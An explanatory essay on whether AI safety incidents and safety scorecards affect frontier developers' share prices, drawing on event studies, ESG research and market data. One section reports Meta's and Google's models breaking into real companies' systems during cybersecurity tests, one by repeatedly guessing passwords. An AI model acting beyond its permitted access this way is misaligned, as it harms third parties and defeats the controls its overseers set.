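
### What researchers have studied

No published event study appears to cover safety incidents at frontier developers. The nearest ones concern companies that use AI.

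*Are companies better off with AI?* (Song, Deng and Wang, 2024) examined 120 failures of AI services at listed companies and found that they reduced the companies' value. Small companies lost proportionally more than large ones, and recent failures did more damage than older ones. Accuracy failures reduced value the most, followed by failures of safety, privacy and fairness.

In February 2023, an advertisement for Alphabet's new chatbot, Bard, showed it giving a wrong answer about a space telescope. Alphabet's shares fell 7.7 percent in a day, cutting the company's market value by about $100 billion. Nobody was hurt, but investors feared that Google was falling behind Microsoft and OpenAI.

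In *How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?*, Durongkadej, Hu and Wang (2024) report a much larger estimate, an average cumulative abnormal return of −21.04 percent after AI incidents, but it comes from only five American companies. Two losses of about 53 percent would produce that average even if the other three companies lost nothing. They also found that the wider financial industry lost 0.13 percent over three days, which is small enough to be an ordinary fluctuation.

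Other studies have measured how news from frontier developers affects other companies' shares. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) looks at model releases by Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and compares companies whose shares are more and less sensitive to AI use. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) covers several pieces of news about AI agents, including one from Anthropic. Share prices fell most at companies whose revenue the agents most directly threatened. Trading in those companies' shares roughly doubled around one of the events, on 24 February, but it also doubled in the comparison group, so heavy trading alone is poor evidence that investors thought the news concerned a particular company.

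Bad news at one company can also move the share prices of others, which makes its effect harder to measure. Brattle's *How Spillover Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions* (2026) gives the example of bad news at the chip maker Intel raising the share price of its competitor AMD. A researcher who compares Intel with an index that includes AMD would then overstate Intel's loss. These effects would be even harder to separate for frontier developers. If an accident at Anthropic sent its customers to Google, Alphabet would gain sales but lose money on its Anthropic shares.

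### How large a loss has to be before anyone can see it

Share prices move every day for no obvious reason. Suppose a developer's abnormal return typically varies by 2 percent a day even without important news. Over three days, this noise adds up to 2 × √3 = 3.46 percent. To stand out at the usual 95 percent level of confidence, a three-day move has to be 1.96 times that, or about 6.8 percent, which is $68 billion for a company worth $1 trillion.

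Random movements in the other direction would hide even a loss of exactly that size about half the time. The true loss would have to be about 9.7 percent to have an 80 percent chance of detection.

Researchers can detect smaller effects by averaging many similar events, because unrelated noise partly cancels out. With 120 events, as in Song and colleagues' sample, the threshold falls to about 0.6 percent if the shares are equally noisy. The table shows how many events researchers would need to detect losses of different sizes at a $1 trillion company.

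| Loss | Share of the company's value | Similar events needed for the average to stand out |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's copyright settlement, $1.5 billion | 0.15 percent | about 2,050 |
| Largest EU fine at Anthropic's recent revenue, $2 billion | 0.2 percent | about 1,150 |
| Meta's August 2026 settlement, $17 billion | 1.7 percent | 16 |
| Deepwater Horizon, $65 billion | 6.5 percent | 2 |

The cost of BP's oil spill, one of the worst in history, would be slightly too small to stand out on its own in the share price of a company worth $1 trillion. It was obvious in BP's shares because BP was worth far less. Almost any fine or settlement that a frontier developer has faced so far would be too small to see in its share price, and investors often expect such costs, which makes the price reaction even smaller.

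The settlement in the third row comes from The Motley Fool's *Stock Market Today, Aug. 26* (2026), which describes volatile trading in Meta that day. Snap, a much smaller social media company, fell 9 percent after Pennsylvania's attorney general sued it over addictive features and child safety, while the S&P 500 index barely moved. Even if Snap's daily noise is as high as 4 percent, that fall exceeds the 7.8 percent needed to stand out. This fits Song and colleagues' finding about small companies, since a lawsuit that could threaten Snap's business might be an ordinary expense for Meta.

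### Meta, Google and Microsoft after the break-ins

In August 2026 Meta said that one of its models had hacked another company during a security test. Cyprus Mail's *Meta AI model hacks company during cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that Irregular, the firm running the test, had mistakenly given the model internet access. Meta's shares were up 0.16 percent, at $589.70, when *Meta-Aktie dennoch in Grün* reported the news. On 7 August they were up another 0.4 percent, at $592.10, according to finanzen.ch's *Meta Platforms (ex Facebook) Aktie News* (2026).

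Those prices imply that Meta's shares rose about 0.6 percent from the close on 5 August. The S&P 500 rose about 0.2 percent over the same two days, so Meta's abnormal return was about +0.4 percent, assuming an alpha of 0 and a beta of 1. With daily noise of 2 percent, the true effect could lie anywhere between about −5.2 and +5.9 percent. Meta was worth roughly $1.5 trillion, so a loss of $75 billion, or about 5 percent, would fall within that range.

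The disclosure also wasn't much of a surprise. Anthropic had reported the same fault in Irregular's tests a week earlier, and investors could have guessed that Irregular's other customers were affected.

Google had a similar incident that took longer to become public. Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL's Gemini Breached Three Real Companies During Cybersecurity Test, Says Report* reports that Gemini entered three companies' systems in May, in one case by repeatedly guessing passwords. Irregular told Google at the end of July, but Google did not disclose the incident until the Wall Street Journal asked in September. Google said Gemini did no harm and stopped each time it recognised that a company was real.

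Alphabet's shares were up 0.25 percent in late trading that Friday. *Google's Gemini AI Hack Leaves GOOG Shares Unmoved* (Holloway, 2026) reported no reaction, but it appeared on Saturday, probably before the exchange had held a full session after the news. Few people trade in the evening, so Friday's late price is weak evidence of what large funds would do on Monday.

Business news moved the same companies' shares much more. Alphabet fell about 4 percent on 5 August, when it announced a reorganisation of its AI divisions and the departure of its chief scientist, Jeff Dean. Investors may have been right to react more to Dean's departure than to Gemini's break-ins, since neither Meta nor Google reported any cost from the incidents. The small reactions to those incidents don't show how investors would respond to an accident that hurt people or led customers to leave.

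Microsoft's share price after the Hugging Face break-in is even less informative, because Microsoft owns only part of OpenAI. Its 24 percent stake is worth about $300 billion at OpenAI's latest valuation of $1.25 trillion. If Microsoft is worth $3.5 trillion, a three-day fall large enough to stand out from normal price swings, 6.8 percent, is $238 billion. OpenAI would have to lose nearly four-fifths of its value for the damage to Microsoft's stake to reach that amount. If daily noise were only 1.5 percent, OpenAI would still have to lose about three-fifths. Lost revenue from OpenAI would add to the effect, but the break-in was unlikely to do damage on that scale.

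### Anthropic's first two weeks on the market

Anthropic is the easiest developer to study in one respect, because its shares are a stake in the developer alone. But their price has moved so much that any effect of its safety practice would be very hard to find.

The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026) reports that Anthropic's shares opened 34 percent above the offer price on 19 November, then lost much of the gain as investors took quick profits and the main indexes fell. The shares fell another 8.5 percent the next day, according to Hindustan Times. CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades* gives a low of $73.85 on 25 November and a record of $122.18 on 3 December. They closed that day at $121.04, according to UA.News' *Anthropic shares rise 8% after volatile Nasdaq debut*.

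| When someone bought | Price | Gain by the close on 3 December |
|---|---|---|
| Offer | $83 | 46 percent |
| Opening, 19 November | $111.50 | 9 percent |
| Highest price that day | $115.10 | 5 percent |
| Close, 20 November | about $88.91 | 36 percent |
| Lowest price, 25 November | $73.85 | 64 percent |

All five buyers own part of Anthropic, which the AI Safety Index graded C+. Anthropic's market value rose by roughly $645 billion between the low and the record, although the index published no new grade in that time.

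Several other explanations fit the timing. The fall came as investors worried about Anthropic's spending commitments and credit rating. The departure of Nvidia's chief executive had also dampened enthusiasm for AI shares generally, according to The Korea Times. During the recovery, analysts at the investment bank Baird recommended the shares and set a target price of $125. Some investors may also have bought because they expected index funds to buy later. The Tech Portal reports that Anthropic could become eligible for the Nasdaq-100 after 15 trading days, which would be around 10 December.

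The supply of shares also affects the price. The offering covered only about 7 percent of the company, so a fairly small group of buyers could move the price a lot. Existing holders can sell about 3.6 billion shares, more than a quarter of the total, before the usual 180-day restriction ends. Those sales may lower the price regardless of what Anthropic does about safety.

It is too early for an event study of Anthropic. *The Social Risks of Generative AI* (Ceccarelli and Wang, 2026) requires at least 70 days of earlier prices to calculate a company's abnormal returns, and Anthropic won't have been trading for that long until early March 2027. Even then, the result may be very imprecise. If the standard deviation of Anthropic's daily abnormal returns is 6 percent, a three-day abnormal return would have to be about 20 percent to be statistically significant, or some $326 billion for a company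 worth $1.6 trillion.

### Why ranking six companies settles little

An investor might check whether companies with better safety grades have had better returns, rather than look at individual events. Six of the nine developers in the AI Safety Index have listed shares or a listed owner: Anthropic, Alphabet, Meta, Z.ai, Alibaba and SpaceX.

With six companies, Spearman's rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be significant at the 5 percent level. The ranking by return would have to match the ranking by grade almost exactly, with at most two pairs of neighbouring companies swapped. Even with a fairly strong true correlation of 0.5, an investor would need about 30 companies for an 80 percent chance of detecting it.

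A match can also easily occur by chance. Two unrelated rankings of six companies will pass this test, in one direction or the other, about 3.3 percent of the time. Someone who tried ten separate periods would have about a 29 percent chance of finding at least one apparently significant result.

The companies haven't been listed together long enough to provide many periods to compare. Measured returns would also depend on the starting price. SpaceX sold its shares at $135 in June and they opened at $150, so investors who bought in the offering would show a higher return than those who bought at the open.

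A strong correlation still wouldn't show that safety caused the returns. Two of the three lowest-graded companies in this group are Chinese, so anything that moves Hong Kong shares would look like an effect of safety. Alphabet has a better safety grade than Meta, and its shares also seem to have done better, though the periods don't match exactly. Alphabet's shares had gained 12 percent in 2026 by mid-September, while Meta's price in early August was about 26 percent below its high of a year before. But Meta's profit per share had fallen from $7.14 to $6.18 over the year, which explains its weak share price more directly than its safety framework does.

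### What known and unknown risks do to returns

Better data wouldn't remove the basic problem, which is that a dangerous company can be a good purchase if its shares are cheap enough. Ceccarelli and Wang set out a model of how this works. They treat an AI accident as a sudden loss whose probability depends on how much AI a company uses and how well it manages the risk. Management quality runs from 0 to 1:

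- chance of an accident = base rate + sensitivity × AI use × (1 − quality)²

Because of the square, raising a terrible company to mediocre prevents more accidents than raising a good company to excellent. With invented values of 1 percent for the base rate, 20 percent for the sensitivity and 1 for AI use, the yearly chance of an accident is 1.8 percent for a careful company with a quality of 0.8 and 13.8 percent for a careless one with a quality of 0.2.

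The price then depends on expected profit and on the return that investors demand:

- price = (normal profit − chance of an accident × loss) ÷ (ordinary return + extra return for accident risk)

If each company normally earns $100 a year, and an accident costs the careful one $60 and the careless one $90, their expected yearly profits are $98.92 and $87.58. Investors ordinarily want an 8 percent return. In the model, the extra return they require rises with the chance of an accident and with the square of the loss, so if the careful company has to offer an extra 0.1 percentage points, the careless one has to offer about 1.7. Carelessness lowers expected profit and raises the required return, which together reduce the price from about $1,220 to about $900.

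| Actual practice | What investors believe | Price | Expected yearly return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Careful | $1,220 | 8.1 percent |
| Careless | Careless | $900 | 9.7 percent |
| Careless | Careful | $1,220 | 7.2 percent |
| Careful | Careless | $900 | 11.0 percent |

The best purchase is a careful company that other investors wrongly consider careless. A safety scorecard can help investors find one only if the share price doesn't already reflect the grades, which it may, since anyone can read the AI Safety Index for free.

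### A test on companies that use AI

Ceccarelli and Wang tested their model on American companies around the release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. They excluded technology companies, so the results concern businesses that use AI rather than those that develop it. They sorted the companies by their existing MSCI ESG scores and measured abnormal returns from one trading day before the release to ten days after.

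The fifth of companies with the lowest scores lost 2.9 percent, while the fifth with the highest scores gained about 1 percent. Most of the effect came from the lowest-scoring companies. After Ceccarelli and Wang adjusted for industry, size, debt and other differences, the bottom fifth did 2.3 percentage points worse than the middle fifth, but the higher-scoring groups hardly differed from one another. The shortfall was larger for low-scoring companies with high exposure to AI, and scores for privacy and data security mattered most.

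Analysts revised their profit forecasts no differently for low-scoring companies than for high-scoring ones. But options that pay out after a severe fall in the share price became relatively more expensive for the low-scoring companies. Ceccarelli and Wang conclude that investors demanded a higher return for bearing the risk of a rare disaster. Option prices could also be useful for assessing frontier developers, because they can reflect investors' fear of an accident before one happens.

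From January 2023 to December 2024, low-scoring companies with high AI exposure outperformed high-scoring ones by about 55 percent cumulatively. Returns did not differ significantly among companies with little exposure. An investor who had avoided the low-scoring, high-exposure companies at the end of 2022 would therefore have missed the better returns.

These results go in the direction the model predicts, but they are too large for it to explain. A gap of 55 percent over two years is more than 24 percent a year. If investors want an 8 percent return from a company indefinitely, a permanent rise of only a third of a percentage point in that return lowers the company's price by 4 percent, roughly the gap that opened in 2022. Even if they expected the extra risk to last just two years, a 4 percent drop would raise returns by only about two percentage points a year. Most of the later gain must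 have come from something else, such as good luck or unexpectedly fast growth.

Relying on a single date is another weakness. On the day OpenAI released ChatGPT, a speech by the chair of the US Federal Reserve sent the S&P 500 up about 3 percent, and other news in those two weeks could also have caused returns to differ between companies with good and bad scores. Ceccarelli and Wang found the same pattern after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, which makes coincidence less likely.

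### Tobacco shares, contented staff and ESG scores

Research from other fields covers far more companies and years. In *The Price of Sin* (2009), Harrison Hong and Marcin Kacperczyk studied American alcohol, tobacco and gambling shares from 1965 to 2006. These earned about 3 percent a year more than comparable shares, after adjustment for common sources of risk. The economists argued that many pension funds and other institutions refused to own them, which kept their prices low for other investors.

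But David Blitz and Frank Fabozzi found in *Sin Stocks Revisited* (2017) that the extra return disappeared once they accounted for the fact that companies that are profitable and invest cautiously tend to have higher returns. That description fits a tobacco company much better than a frontier developer with hundreds of billions of dollars in computing commitments. Judging by the orders for Anthropic's offering, few investors are refusing to own AI shares either, so shares in a developer with an F for safety probably don't trade at the kind of discount tobacco shares do.

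Alex Edmans' *Does the Stock Market Fully Value Intangibles?* (2011) provides evidence that good practice can raise returns. He followed the companies on a published list of the 100 best American employers from 1984 to 2009. Their shares returned 3.5 percent a year more than their risk explained, and 2.1 percent a year more than their industries. The list was public, so investors seem to have been slow to recognize the value of being a good employer, which is hard to measure.

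The same could be true of safety scorecards, which is probably the best argument for using them to choose shares. But contented employees work harder and stay longer, so their employer gets most of the benefit, whereas much of the benefit of AI safeguards goes to strangers. Edmans also had a hundred companies and a quarter of a century of returns to study.

Research on environmental ratings suggests that a long run of high returns can be a poor guide to future returns. Lubos Pastor, Robert Stambaugh and Lucian Taylor, in *Dissecting Green Returns* (2022), found that shares with good environmental ratings beat those with bad ones by a cumulative 174 percentage points between late 2012 and the end of 2020. They attributed the gap to an unexpected rise in concern about the climate, which pushed up the prices of the highly rated shares, and expected those shares to return less afterwards. A surge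 of public alarm about AI could raise the most careful developer's share price in the same way. Existing shareholders would gain, but later buyers might earn lower returns.

Because raters disagree, all such results tend to understate any real link between ratings and returns. The average correlation of 0.54 between ESG agencies' ratings allows a rough estimate of the effect. If every agency measures the same underlying quality with independent errors, each rating has a correlation of √0.54, or about 0.73, with the true quality. A real difference in returns of 4 percentage points would then appear as about 2.9 points. Nobody can make this estimate with any confidence for safety scorecards, which have existed for only about two years and cover few companies.

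### Who gets hurt affects what shareholders lose

Shares often recover after a disaster. Rory Knight and Deborah Pretty examined 15 corporate catastrophes in *The Impact of Catastrophes on Shareholder Value* (1996). On average, the companies initially lost almost 8 percent of their value and made it up within about 50 trading days, but those that didn't recover were still down almost 15 percent after a year. CrowdStrike's shares fell by about 36 percent in the weeks after its faulty update in July 2024 and were back above their earlier price in November, so investors who sold at the bottom would have done better to keep them, even though the company had made a serious mistake.

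Share prices fall further after more serious harm when the company clearly has to pay for it. Gunther Capelle-Blancard and Marie-Aude Laguna studied 64 explosions at chemical plants and refineries between 1990 and 2005. The companies that owned the sites lost an average of 1.3 percent of their market value over two days. Each death or serious injury corresponded to a loss of about $164 million, and a release of toxic chemicals to a loss of about $1 billion.

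Everyone knows who owns a chemical plant, but victims of a hacker who used an AI model would find it harder to make the developer pay. Research on fines suggests that this difference matters a great deal. *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (2017), by John Armour, Colin Mayer and Andrea Polo, examined British financial firms that regulators had punished. When a firm had wronged its own customers or investors, its shares lost far more value than the fine. Across the whole sample, the reputational loss was almost nine times as large as the penalty. But when the wrongdoing had hurt outsiders, the shares lost nothing and may even have risen slightly. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) proposes an event study of American bank fines modelled on their work.

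Jonathan Karpoff, John Lott and Eric Wehrly had found something similar for American companies that broke environmental rules. Shareholders' losses were about equal to the legal penalties and clean-up costs, with no sign of a further loss from damaged reputation.

If investors treat AI companies the same way, a developer whose agent leaked its customers' files would lose much more on the stock market than one whose model helped a criminal attack a stranger.
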